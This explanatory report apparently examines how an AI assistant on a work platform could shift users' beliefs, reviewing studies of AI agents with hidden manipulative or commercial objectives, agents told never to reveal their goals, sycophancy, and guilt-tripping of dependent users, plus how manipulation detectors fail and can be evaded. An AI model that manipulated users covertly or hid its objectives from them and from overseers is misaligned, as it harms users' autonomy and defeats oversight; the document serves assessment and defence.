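*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that people who discussed their own side of a political issue with an AI softened towards their opponents straight away. Those who had to argue for the other side seemed to benefit more slowly, but their improved understanding of the other perspective may have lasted longer. This would fit the evidence on self-persuasion from debating, and it suggests that a survey taken right after a conversation can miss a delayed effect. The sample was small, and too few people took part without AI to provide a reliable baseline.

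Other long trials are mainly about people's relationships with AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, varied how people communicated with a chatbot and what they talked about. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. These outcomes can change without a change in political opinions, and vice versa, so an assessor shouldn't cite the trial as evidence either way on beliefs about the bill.

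In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 3,534 people. They changed models' internal activations to make the models seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment.

After four weeks, people saw the relationship-seeking AI relatively more as a friend than as a tool, and their beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious had shifted. This is evidence that repeated use can change beliefs, but these beliefs were about AI itself, with which the participants had just had a month of vivid experience. Tally would have to change Mara's mind about employment law, which she also learns about from her own work, her colleagues and the newspapers.

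### Emotional dependence

Kirk and colleagues also found that, over four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI, how much people wanted to use it stopped matching how much they enjoyed it. The conversations brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social wellbeing. A product can therefore keep its users without doing them much good, and the company can't assume that people who come back every day are satisfied.

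Emotional dependence could affect beliefs by bringing users back more often, which leaves less time for a change in belief to fade between conversations. Dependent users may also avoid disagreeing with an AI that feels like a friend, or talk less with people who would challenge its views. These are reasonable guesses that trials haven't yet tested.

Studies of the companion app Replika, reviewed in the paper on the trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, found that dependent users often saw the chatbot as having needs they had to look after. A company could exploit this by having the companion respond to a user's goodnight by saying it will be lonely, or by asking a question that is awkward to ignore. This might add only a few minutes to the conversation, but it pressures the user just when she has decided to stop.

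The assessor can test for this without real users. Test accounts could say goodbye to Tally 200 times, after conversations of different lengths, and graders could record whether it accepts the goodbye, raises a new subject or tries to make the user feel guilty. Half the accounts should have earlier conversations in which the user says they are lonely. If Tally accepts the goodbye 95% of the time with ordinary users and 60% of the time with lonely ones, the company has a serious problem even if the average looks acceptable.

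Measuring dependence in real users takes more care, because people can use a system heavily without depending on it. Mara, for example, opens Tally every day partly because it finds her work. The assessor could ask users how much they would have to be paid to go a week without talking to Tally, while keeping their jobs and credits, and then pay a random few of them to do it. A user who asks for $5 and hardly notices the week is probably not dependent, but one who asks for $200, or who accepts $20 and starts talking to Tally again on the second day, may well be.

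### How dropout and self-selection mislead

Dropout can bias any follow-up survey, and it tends to get worse as a study goes on. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people, and 814 finished all four sessions. Sheen began with 632 people and had 350 left after eighteen weeks. Sheen suspects that people's views on kidney sales affected who dropped out.

When users leave, average beliefs can appear to shift even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 100 users rate the claim that the bill would hurt workers. The 50 who favour the bill give the claim 30 points and the other 50 give it 70, so the average is 50. Half of those who favour the bill then get annoyed with Tally and leave. The average among the remaining 75 is nearly 57, and the company appears to have moved its users by nearly 7 points.

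Comparing each person with her own earlier answer solves that problem, but the average can still be misleading if people whose views move in one direction are more likely to quit. Suppose half the users move 5 points towards the company and half move 5 points away, so the true average shift is zero. If half of those who moved away quit before the last survey, the remaining users will show an average shift of 1.7 points towards the company.

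A control group helps only if similar people leave both groups. When return rates differ, the assessor can calculate the lowest and highest estimates of Tally's effect, known as Lee bounds. Suppose 80% of the control group returns and 70% of the Tally group. The extra 10 percentage points are 12.5% of the control group's returners. The assessor removes that share from the top of the control group's scores and compares the groups, then puts those people back, removes the same share from the bottom and compares again. If Tally's effect stays above zero both times, dropout probably didn't create it. The method assumes that using Tally doesn't make some people more likely to leave and others less likely.

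Self-selection causes similar trouble in data from ordinary use. If the heaviest users of a chatbot are the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Tally's company might search millions of records and find a link between daily use and opposition to the bill, but it couldn't show which came first unless someone had measured what users believed before they started.

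### A twelve-week test of Tally

The assessor could recruit new users who don't earn money through Tally, so income can't explain the result. Each would have one ten-minute conversation a week for twelve weeks and receive the same fee whatever they said. The assessor would assign the conversation topics at random.

| Group | Weeks 1–8 | Weeks 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Long exposure | The bill | The bill |
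| Short exposure | Unrelated subjects | The bill |
| Comparison | Unrelated subjects | Unrelated subjects |

Everyone spends the same amount of time with Tally, so all three groups have the same chance to get used to it and trust it. The only difference between the first two groups is that one discusses the bill twelve times and the other four. Participants should use the same version of Tally as the public, with no added instruction to persuade.

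An outside polling firm would measure beliefs before the first conversation, in week 13 and in week 25, using the disguised survey described earlier. Week 13 is a week after the last conversation, so the responses won't simply reflect a conversation that has just ended. The survey should include related subjects, such as unions and the minimum wage, in case a change of belief has spread to them. It should also ask people for their reasons in their own words. If the long-exposure group often gives reasons that appeared in Tally's answers and the comparison group rarely does, those answers probably contributed to the long-exposure group's beliefs.

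The assessor can compare the results with what the arithmetic predicts. If each conversation adds 3 points and 60% of the effect remains a week later, the long-exposure group should be about 4.5 points above the comparison group in week 13, and the short-exposure group about 3.9. These figures are too close to tell apart, which would suggest that the effect levels off early. At 90% retention they would be about 19 and 9, and the difference would be easy to detect. The survey in week 25 would show how much of the effect is left after three months without Tally.

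Answers given three months apart vary more than answers given on the same day, so the assessor might allow for a standard deviation of 25 points in people's shifts. Detecting a difference of 4.5 points would then take about 480 people in each group. If 35% don't answer the week 13 survey, the study has to start with about 745 in each group, or about 2,200 in total. At $3 a conversation, the fees would total at most about $80,000.

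The company could switch off Tally's memory between sessions for a random half of the users in every group. This would test whether what Tally remembers about users makes it more persuasive. The test needs no extra participants, but it would detect only a fairly large difference.

Researchers should keep surveying people who stop talking with Tally, and pay them separately for answering. The main analysis should again compare the groups assigned by the lottery, regardless of how many conversations each person had.

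The study would pay participants to talk with Tally for two hours in total about a subject someone else chose, whereas Mara talks with it every day about her own life. If the test finds a shift that grows between four conversations and twelve, the company should take it very seriously. If it finds nothing, the assessor can fairly say that a dozen short conversations about the bill don't change new users' beliefs much, but can't say the same about a year of Mara's daily conversations.

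## Detecting manipulation and hidden objectives

Manipulative language is a poor guide to whether anyone's belief changed, and an operator's hidden objective may not show in the language at all. This limits what software can detect by scanning conversations for manipulation. Tally's company or a regulator might still prefer such software to the twelve-week test of Tally, because it could scan a million conversations overnight, while the test would take half a year and more than two thousand people.

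### What a manipulation detector learns

A manipulation detector is a program or prompted language model that labels text as manipulative or not. To build or test one, researchers need conversations that people have already labelled. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides 4,000 labelled dialogues from film scripts. The researchers looked for dialogues likely to contain manipulation, partly by searching for 175 typical phrases, and had three students label each dialogue. About 70% of the dialogues in the dataset count as manipulative.

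The manipulation label usually means that at least two of the three students thought a character was using language to influence or control someone's state of mind for the character's own benefit. The students often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.596 on kappa, a statistic where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The label also doesn't measure whether the manipulation worked, since the target is a fictional character.

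Without examples to learn from, GPT-4 Turbo labelled 65.7% of the test dialogues correctly, less than the roughly 69% it would have scored by calling every dialogue manipulative. It wrongly flagged 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues, and GPT-4 models tended to mistake swearing for manipulation. Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, flagged 879 of the 899. Training Llama-2-13B on the dataset raised its accuracy to 76.8%. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

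Films are also an odd source for everyday speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) used reality television instead, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) used 5,000 dialogues from web videos. These datasets are more natural, but they still show people manipulating one another. Tally would probably be calm, polite and helpful while it steered Mara, so a detector trained on couples' arguments might miss the steering.

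Some researchers do study AI systems. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) lists AI-LieDar, which uses 2,160 simulated episodes to examine how AI agents trade off truthfulness against usefulness. A detector based on truthfulness could catch Tally inventing a statistic about the bill. It would have more trouble catching an assistant that told users only true things but left out half of the relevant facts.

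### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of Tally's conversations is manipulative. A detector catches 90% of the manipulative ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not manipulative | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
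| **Total** | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct, even though the detector classifies about 95% of conversations correctly. There are so many harmless conversations that the small share it misclassifies produces most of the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

GPT-4 Turbo would do much worse with the error rates it had on the film dialogues. It caught 68% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flagged 35% of the others, so only about one alarm in 500 would be right. On the film dialogues, 79% of its alarms were right, but most of those dialogues were manipulative. An assessor who sees a reported precision of 79% should ask how common manipulation was in the test data.

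An alarm can still help people decide which conversations to read first. In the example, it raises the chance that a conversation is manipulative from 0.1% to 1.8%. If a second detector with the same error rates checked the flagged conversations, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about a quarter of the conversations flagged by both would be manipulative. The second detector would help much less if both wrongly flagged swearing as manipulation.

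The company might instead track the share of conversations that the detector flags. If an update made manipulation ten times as common, raising it to 1 in 100 conversations, the flagged share would rise only from 5.1% to 5.9%. With 100,000 conversations from each version, that difference is far too large to be chance, but the new version's tone might just set off more false alarms. To check for this, people should read a random sample of flagged conversations from both versions without knowing which version produced them.

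### PUPPET and real changes of belief

Even correctly flagging manipulation wouldn't show that the user's belief had changed. Shen and colleagues measured belief change in PUPPET, a set of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each person chose an everyday question and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

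The researchers used five kinds of hidden objective:

| Hidden objective | Example of a user's question | Statement the user rated |
|---|---|---|
| Make the user dependent and keep them engaged | What can I do about feeling lonely? | AI can give emotional support |
| Put productivity before wellbeing | Should I spend more time on my career? | Overworking can improve people's lives |
| Get personal data or weaken privacy | Can I trust companies with my data? | Companies generally act in users' interests |
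| Sell something | Should I start investing? | Investing more is generally good, even at high risk |
| Influence what the user thinks about an issue | Should schools allow AI in class? | AI tools can help people learn |

Each objective had a harmful version and a prosocial version meant to benefit the user. In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o pursued one of these versions, with or without the user's personal profile. At each turn it could choose from three manipulative tactics, such as flattery or an appeal to fear, or use none. In the other two conditions it gave balanced advice, again with or without the profile. When GPT-4o pursued a harmful version, people had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief.

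The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation with prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated best with the size of the belief shift, at 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The correlations for the *MentalManip* prompt (−0.022) and AI-LieDar's (0.007) were not statistically significant. Shen and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulative language is a different task from predicting how much someone's belief will change.

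That is probably true, but this test exaggerates how badly the detectors did. It used the absolute shift, which doesn't distinguish people who were persuaded by a sales pitch from people who recognized it and moved the other way. A detector could identify every sales pitch and still show no correlation with the size of the shift.

The paper gives a signed result only for the best score, and that correlation was even lower, at 0.095. A plain signed shift may also be the wrong measure, because successful agents with opposite objectives could produce shifts that cancel out. For example, a harmful agent might tell a lonely user that AI is all the company she needs, while a prosocial one encourages her to call a friend. A fairer test would count each shift as positive if it went towards the objective of that person's agent. It would also include the classifiers that researchers have trained for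 this purpose, since here a prompted GPT-4o did all the scoring.

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the second rating directly. Correlations between the predicted and actual signed shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46 across four models. Adding the user's age, personality and other details made little difference for most models.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the models were also given each person's first rating, and extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle. If the two ratings correlate at 0.73, as assumed earlier for the Tally study, a rule based only on this tendency would reach a correlation of about 0.37 without using the conversations. The paper doesn't report how well the first rating alone would have done.

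When GPT-4o had no personal details, its predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change their answer. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than both, at 16.6. An assessor could perhaps use such predictions to choose which conversations to read, but shouldn't use them to estimate how far Tally has moved anyone.

### When a hidden objective is enough

Detectors mostly look for tactics, such as guilt or false urgency, but an AI agent with a hidden objective may manipulate people without them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Those who talked with a manipulative agent were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options than those who talked with a neutral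 one. According to Shen and colleagues, who review the trial, agents with only a covert objective were nearly as effective as those with explicit psychological strategies.

The decisions were hypothetical, and a preference isn't the same as a belief. But a much larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind had broadly similar results. Akbulut and colleagues compared a version of Gemini 3 Pro instructed to use manipulative tactics with one given only a covert goal. In the public policy task, the first version used such tactics more than three times as often. Both versions changed more people's views on policy than static cards that also argued for one side, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two versions in how many people changed their views.

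Tactics did seem to matter in some cases. The version instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's existing views in the finance task and got more people to switch sides in the health task. People were also less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had made them doubt their environment or maligned other groups. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for how many they tested. A model may also appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, in which case the appeal didn't cause the failure to persuade.

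A count of manipulative tactics can therefore fall sharply after an update even though the system is just as good at changing people's minds. The count may also depend on whether the assessor tested the model with simulated users or real people, because the model used more manipulative tactics with simulated users. Results also transfer poorly between countries. When Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in the US and UK, they found a significant difference in 22 of 24 comparisons.

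### Showing users the tactics

Several of the PUPPET researchers then tested what happens when users can see the manipulation during the conversation. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, they recruited 488 people in the US to ask an AI agent for advice. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, always had a harmful hidden objective. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used an interface called DISARM.

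After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM interrupted with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each reply that used a manipulative tactic had a small tag under it classifying the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could open the reply to see the phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might affect them and what objective it might serve. A summary, designed like a nutrition label, showed how many replies had used such tactics.

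People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the agent's objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for those with DISARM. The difference was 12.1 points after adjusting for the topic (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This comparison used signed shifts, unlike the main comparison in PUPPET.

The paper describes the effect as a 78% reduction, but the difference in points is easier to interpret. The researchers steered people towards topics they had rated low, and those ratings would probably have risen a little anyway. If that rise accounts for 3 points of the shift in each group, the tags removed almost all of the agent's effect. But people who had just read that the agent was manipulating them may not have wanted to admit that it had worked. The researchers asked only once, straight after the conversation, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts.

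A bigger practical problem is that DISARM read the agent's plan for each reply, which specified the tactic and objective, so it didn't have to detect them. The researchers also tried to identify manipulation from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier barely agreed with them, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers gave up on this approach.

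If Tally's company used an ordinary detector instead, most of its warnings could be false, as in the base-rate example. Every agent in this study was manipulative, so nobody saw a false warning. The study therefore can't show whether frequent false warnings would make users ignore real ones or reject good advice. A follow-up should give some people warnings about an honest agent.

The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages written by the DISARM group. In about 40% of them, people carried on the conversation without objecting. The more often people did this, the further they tended to move towards the agent's objective (r = 0.28). Those who argued with the advice or expressed an emotional reaction, such as disbelief, tended to move less. Fewer than 5% of messages directly challenged the agent's motives, and these challenges had no reliable link with the direction of the shift.

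This analysis was exploratory, and a correlation of r = 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. People who already agreed with the agent had less reason to object, so their lack of resistance may be a sign of persuasion rather than a cause of it. To test whether arguing back protects people, researchers could ask a randomly chosen group of users to question each recommendation before they reply.

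### Slant set by the operator

An operator can influence people without using anything a reader would call a tactic. In the experiment with 1,506 writers described in the first section, the AI system only suggested text, yet the writers' opinions moved towards its suggestions. Each suggestion could be a reasonable sentence about social media. The slant came from which sentences the system kept offering, so a detector that labels one sentence at a time would have little to flag.

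Advertising inside chatbots raises the same problem. Users can see that somebody paid for a labelled advertisement, but it is harder to notice when payment changes the advice itself. PUPPET included a version of this, in which someone might ask whether mental health apps work and get an agent with a hidden commercial objective. The related statement was that paid tools are generally more effective than free practices. In the DISARM study, one user asked the agent to "stop pushing the paid apps", but most people never challenged its motives.

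The experiments don't show how much real advertisers gain, because the researchers wrote the objectives and told the agent to pursue them. A company that sells advertising might give its assistant a much weaker instruction, such as to mention a sponsor where relevant. Even that instruction could affect many purchases and beliefs over millions of conversations.

Operators can also slant political answers through the system prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts. Users noticed because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. They would have had much more trouble noticing an instruction that made Grok slightly less favourable to one bill, and only in answers about that bill.

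Asking the system about its instructions is a weak test. The agents in both PUPPET and the DISARM study were instructed never to reveal their objective. An assistant may also describe its instructions wrongly without intending to hide them. Comparing what the system does under different conditions is a better test.

### Comparing accounts and versions

The paired accounts used earlier to check whether Tally offered critics less work can also reveal slanted answers. One user might depend on Tally for a third of her income, while the other has a full-time job elsewhere. If Tally mentions the bill's benefits in 70% of its answers to the employed user and 40% to the dependent one, it is describing the bill differently to each.

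This comparison would miss a slant that affects everyone equally. To find one, the assessor could compare Tally with the underlying model it runs on, without the company's instructions, if the developer sells access to it. The assessor should also ask about a bill in which the company has no interest. Suppose graders rate 100 pairs of answers about each bill from 0 (strongly for) to 100 (strongly against), without knowing which system wrote them:

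| | Platform bill | School meals bill |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | 52 | 50 |
| Tally | 64 | 52 |
| **Difference** | **12** | **2** |

Tally is 12 points more negative than the underlying model about the platform bill, but only 2 points more negative about school meals. The extra 10 points are specific to the bill that affects the company. If the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 6 to 14, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

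The company should explain the measured difference, even though it wouldn't prove that anyone told Tally to oppose the bill. Tally might search the web and find mostly industry news, or the company might have trained it further on documents its own staff wrote. If the same company built the underlying model, that model could share the slant, and the comparison would understate the problem.

Comparing versions over time helps narrow down the cause. The assessor could ask the same 200 questions every week and keep the answers. If Tally's answers turned against the bill in the week the company began to lobby against it, and no new evidence appeared that week, an instruction from the company becomes a more likely explanation. If the answers changed when the model's developer released an update, the company may not have caused the change. Assessors need to start early, because they can't question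 a version that the company has withdrawn.

To test whether advertising affects recommendations, the assessor can swap company names. Suppose an insurer called Northbank pays to advertise on Tally and one called Harrow doesn't. The assessor writes pairs of policy descriptions and asks Tally which policy to buy. Each description appears equally often under each name, so an assistant with no preference between the companies should choose Northbank about half the time. Choosing it in 240 of 400 questions would be far more than chance would produce. Northbank's reputation may also explain the preference, so the assessor should repeat the test on a version of Tally from before the advertising contract, if one is available.

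A new test account doesn't have a year of conversations behind it, and a system might learn to treat lonely or dependent users differently in ways that a short profile doesn't trigger. The company could also recognise the assessor's accounts and give them better answers. Real users can help with both problems by donating their transcripts. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their transcripts can't show what Tally would have told them under other conditions.

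### What a transcript leaves out

Payment and dependence can influence Mara without leaving any trace in Tally's words. A transcript of their conversations might show Tally offering her credits for a post about the bill, thanking her politely when she wrote it, and finding her a translation job the next morning. Nothing in it would set off a detector. The transcript wouldn't show that a post in favour of the bill earned 30 cents less, or that users who criticised the company waited three days longer for work.

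The assessor therefore needs records from outside the conversations:

| What the assessor wants to know | Records to ask for |
|---|---|
| Did payment depend on opinion? | The text of every paid or rejected post, with the amount and the reason |
| Did critics get less work? | Job offers, ratings and suspensions, with dates |
| Did anyone pay for favourable answers? | Advertising, sponsorship and commission contracts |
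| What had the company told Tally to do? | Every dated version of its instructions, including those for particular groups of users |
| What did training reward? | Guidelines for human raters and the measures the company used to choose between versions |

These records are most useful together. Suppose 500 users criticise the company in conversations with Tally, and their job offers fall by 15% over the next month, while offers to users with similar skills, ratings and hours stay the same. An assessor would need both the conversations and the job records to see this pattern, which suggests a penalty for criticism. Users who are annoyed with Tally may also have started turning down jobs, so the assessor should count the jobs Tally offered, not the ones users accepted.

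A company may also leave things out, or not know what its own system has learned to do. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, for example, described several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. The instructions would not have included "flatter the user". An assessor who finds nothing suspicious in Tally's instructions therefore still has to test how Tally behaves.

An assessor can check whether the disclosed instructions are complete by giving them to the same version of the model, with the same search tools and user history, and comparing this copy's answers with those from the live product. If the copy rates the bill at 53 and the live Tally rates it at 64, the company's disclosure is missing something that affects the answers.

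## Choosing safeguards

If an assessor finds that Tally pays 30 cents more for posts against the bill, the company can fix that in an afternoon by paying the same for both sides. The right fix is much less clear if a year of daily conversations has turned users against the bill. Researchers have rarely tested safeguards by measuring beliefs, so most of the evidence is about what people buy, whose advice they follow or whom they trust.

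### Safeguards for what the system says

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* proposes choosing safeguards based on how a system influences people, as well as the harm that follows. Harm varies from person to person. For example, a chatbot that gets people to count calories could help one user and hurt another who is already underweight. The paper describes six mechanisms and ranks them by how likely each is to undermine someone's ability to decide for themselves, based on the researchers' judgement rather than measurement. The last two columns apply the ranking to Tally.

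| Mechanism | Risk | What Tally might do | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Higher | Invent a figure for jobs lost | Check figures against a source before replying |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Hint that critics get less work | Train against threats, then test with critical accounts |
| Human-like features | Intermediate | Say that it will miss Mara | Remove claims to have feelings |
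| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Praise her judgement whenever she complains | Stop rewarding approval alone in training |
| Presentation of choices | Intermediate | List the bill's costs but not its benefits | Give the best evidence on both sides |
| Personalisation | Lower | Use her worries about rent to pick an argument | Keep job data out of political answers |

The paper suggests several tools for developers, most of which have known weaknesses. Instructions to the model are easy to add but can easily fail. People who rate replies for training may not notice manipulation. The paper doesn't test how well the tools work against manipulation and recommends more research on this.

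It also leaves out coercion, exploitation and anything that only a government could do, so payment and economic dependence need safeguards of their own.

### Separating pay from opinions

The simplest safeguard is not to pay for opinions. Tally could still pay Mara for surveys and translations, at rates that don't depend on what she concludes. In the bribery experiment described earlier, bribes stopped distorting the referee's decision once she could keep both of them no matter who won. The company loses little by this unless its aim was to get the posts. The safeguard fails if pay still depends on opinions in some other way, such as through a bonus for widely shared posts, so the assessor should repeat the test with paired posts whenever the pay formula changes.

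When the job is to recommend something, Tally can have people record their evaluation before they learn which option pays a commission. *Self-Deception Can Guide Financial Advice* (Kish, 2020) reports that learning about the commission late removed its effect on recommendations in the investment experiment described earlier. But Mara would probably work out within a week or two which answer earns more, so the safeguard suits one-off tasks better than regular work.

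### How disclosure affects the adviser

Disclosure appeals to companies because they can keep the payment and just tell people about it, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students advised other students on the value of jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the other student guessed accurately suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested $20.16 if the other student didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if a note in bold type revealed it.

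Cain's dissertation describes the experiment, which had 147 participants. Advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated by $3.32 over their own private estimates without disclosure, and by more than $7 with it. The students receiving the advice didn't discount it enough to make up for this, so disclosure made their guesses less accurate. The researchers suggest that advisers felt less guilty once the students had been warned, or exaggerated more because they expected their advice to be discounted.

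Both explanations could apply to Mara if she recommends things to other users for credits. The second doesn't require guilt, so it could also apply to an AI system that feels none. If Tally's developers train it to make sales, and a label makes users more cautious, the training could reward Tally for selling harder. The assessor can check for this by asking Tally the same questions with the label on and off.

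*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) later found that disclosure can improve advice when advisers are able to refuse the conflict of interest. Advisers in its experiments helped people estimate the number of dots in a grid. When they couldn't avoid the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse, on average 92 dots too high compared with 29 without disclosure. When advisers in the next experiment could refuse the conflict, 33% of those who would have to disclose it accepted it, compared with 63% of those who wouldn't. Their advice was then on average only 8 dots too high with disclosure, compared with 62 without. Disclosure helped mainly because it led more advisers to refuse the conflict.

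The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) reports that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put clients first, but made it worse where people expected advisers to look after themselves. In the experiment summarised in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure.

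Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that several experiments favourable to disclosure made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Doctors who take money from a drug company may sincerely believe that its drug is best, and a patient can't easily tell whether they are right. A slanted answer about a complicated bill is also hard to detect. A disclosure rule therefore seems most useful to Tally's users if it leads the company to drop a sponsor it would be embarrassed to name.

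### How disclosure affects the person advised

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sah describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers either $5 or a lottery that was worth less on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, they trusted him less, but 42% chose the lottery. Some didn't want to suggest that he was biased or cost him his bonus. The passengers were complying with advice they trusted less, and an assessor who looked only at their choices would have missed this.

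The pressure fell when people learned about the conflict from someone else. In one of Sah's experiments, 84% followed bad advice when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when a third party did. In another, letting people reconsider after the adviser had left cut compliance from 88% to 50%. The pressure may be weaker with a chatbot, since nobody has to face it in person, but Mara also relies on the company for work. A notice from an outside organisation, which she could read before opening Tally, would be safer than one from Tally itself.

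Even a well-designed notice may change very little. In a trial with about 1,900 people, the Cleveland Clinic mailed some patients a letter before their appointment disclosing their doctor's financial ties. Of these patients, 57% knew about the ties, but the letters had no detectable effect on trust in the doctor or the hospital. Sah points out that it is hard to look for another doctor when you are ill.

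Disclosure has a drawback even when the adviser is honest. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, found that disclosure made people think worse of an adviser's character even when they could see that the advice was good. If every answer from Tally carried a warning, users might ignore sound advice about their rights at work.

According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), there has been comparatively little systematic research on disclosure in AI advertising. One of the closest tests is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In its experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books.

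Warning people beforehand and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book to 55.5%, which wasn't a statistically significant drop. The published standard errors are compatible with a true reduction of up to about 12 points, but even then nearly half would have chosen a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent reduced the share further, to 40.7%, but made it harder for people to tell which books it had promoted. An operator who wants to avoid detection may therefore have to accept less influence. The experiments measured choices, so they don't show whether the chatbot changed what people believed about the books.

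### Making it affordable to leave

Switching away from Tally would cost Mara about $100 a week for ten weeks, and she has $600 saved. If she could take her ratings with her and rebuild her income in four weeks, she would lose only $400. The company could instead give four weeks' notice before cutting anyone off. If she used those weeks to build a reputation elsewhere while still earning through Tally, the remaining six would cost $600, just within her savings. Neither safeguard helps much if no other platform has work in her language, so supporting a second supplier may also be necessary.

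Fixed rules address the fear of losing work for the wrong opinion. Tally could publish how it allocates jobs and require a person to approve every suspension, except for a short freeze when fraud is suspected. This requires staff time and reduces the company's flexibility. Opinions can also still affect who gets work under such rules, for instance if a "professionalism" score falls whenever someone complains about the company.

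Some of these measures already exist for AI services. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, and Anthropic lets people bring memories from another assistant into Claude. These tools transfer conversations and preferences, but not clients or work ratings. A transferred history could also carry over the old system's influence if it includes a note that Mara dislikes regulation, so she should be able to read and edit it first.

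Advance notice also matters when users depend on a system emotionally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it abruptly removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. The complaints show that a sudden withdrawal can upset people, but not that notice protects their beliefs. No published trial appears to have tested whether portability, notice or fixed rules change what users of AI services believe.

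Competition may also interact with disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who estimated the value of jars of coins and had a reputation to protect. Reputation curbed self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure. If Tally's company introduces a notice in the same month that a rival supplier appears, the assessor shouldn't assume that the two benefits add up.

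### Limiting repeated influence

A limit on session length is easy to introduce, and OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. But how often Tally discusses the bill probably matters more. In the earlier example, each weekly conversation moved a user 3 points, and the total shift levelled off at about 16. Halving the effect of each conversation would reduce that total to 8, while having the conversations monthly would reduce it to 5.

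The company could therefore stop Tally from mentioning the bill unless Mara asks, and leave her free to look for work as often as she likes. This suggestion is based on a calculation, not a trial. The restriction wouldn't protect a user who asks about the bill every day, and refusing to answer her would withhold useful information.

Memory limits could be similarly selective. Tally needs to remember that Mara translates legal documents, but not how she votes. The evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive is fairly weak, so the benefit may be small. Still, letting users delete political topics from memory has little downside, and it is worth testing by giving a random half of users the option.

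Prompting people to look elsewhere has somewhat better support, though not from trials on beliefs. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions that favoured sponsored airlines. Ten open models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price of the alternative, in 46.9% of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. Tally could provide such a table by default, listing the evidence for and against the bill and linking to the company's and the unions' arguments.

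The study tested only models, so it can't show whether users would think to ask for a table or read it carefully. In another test, two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. Comparing payday lenders also wouldn't help someone who shouldn't borrow from any of them. Warnings inside the conversation, such as the DISARM labels, reduced belief shifts in one trial, but they relied on access to the chatbot's hidden plan.

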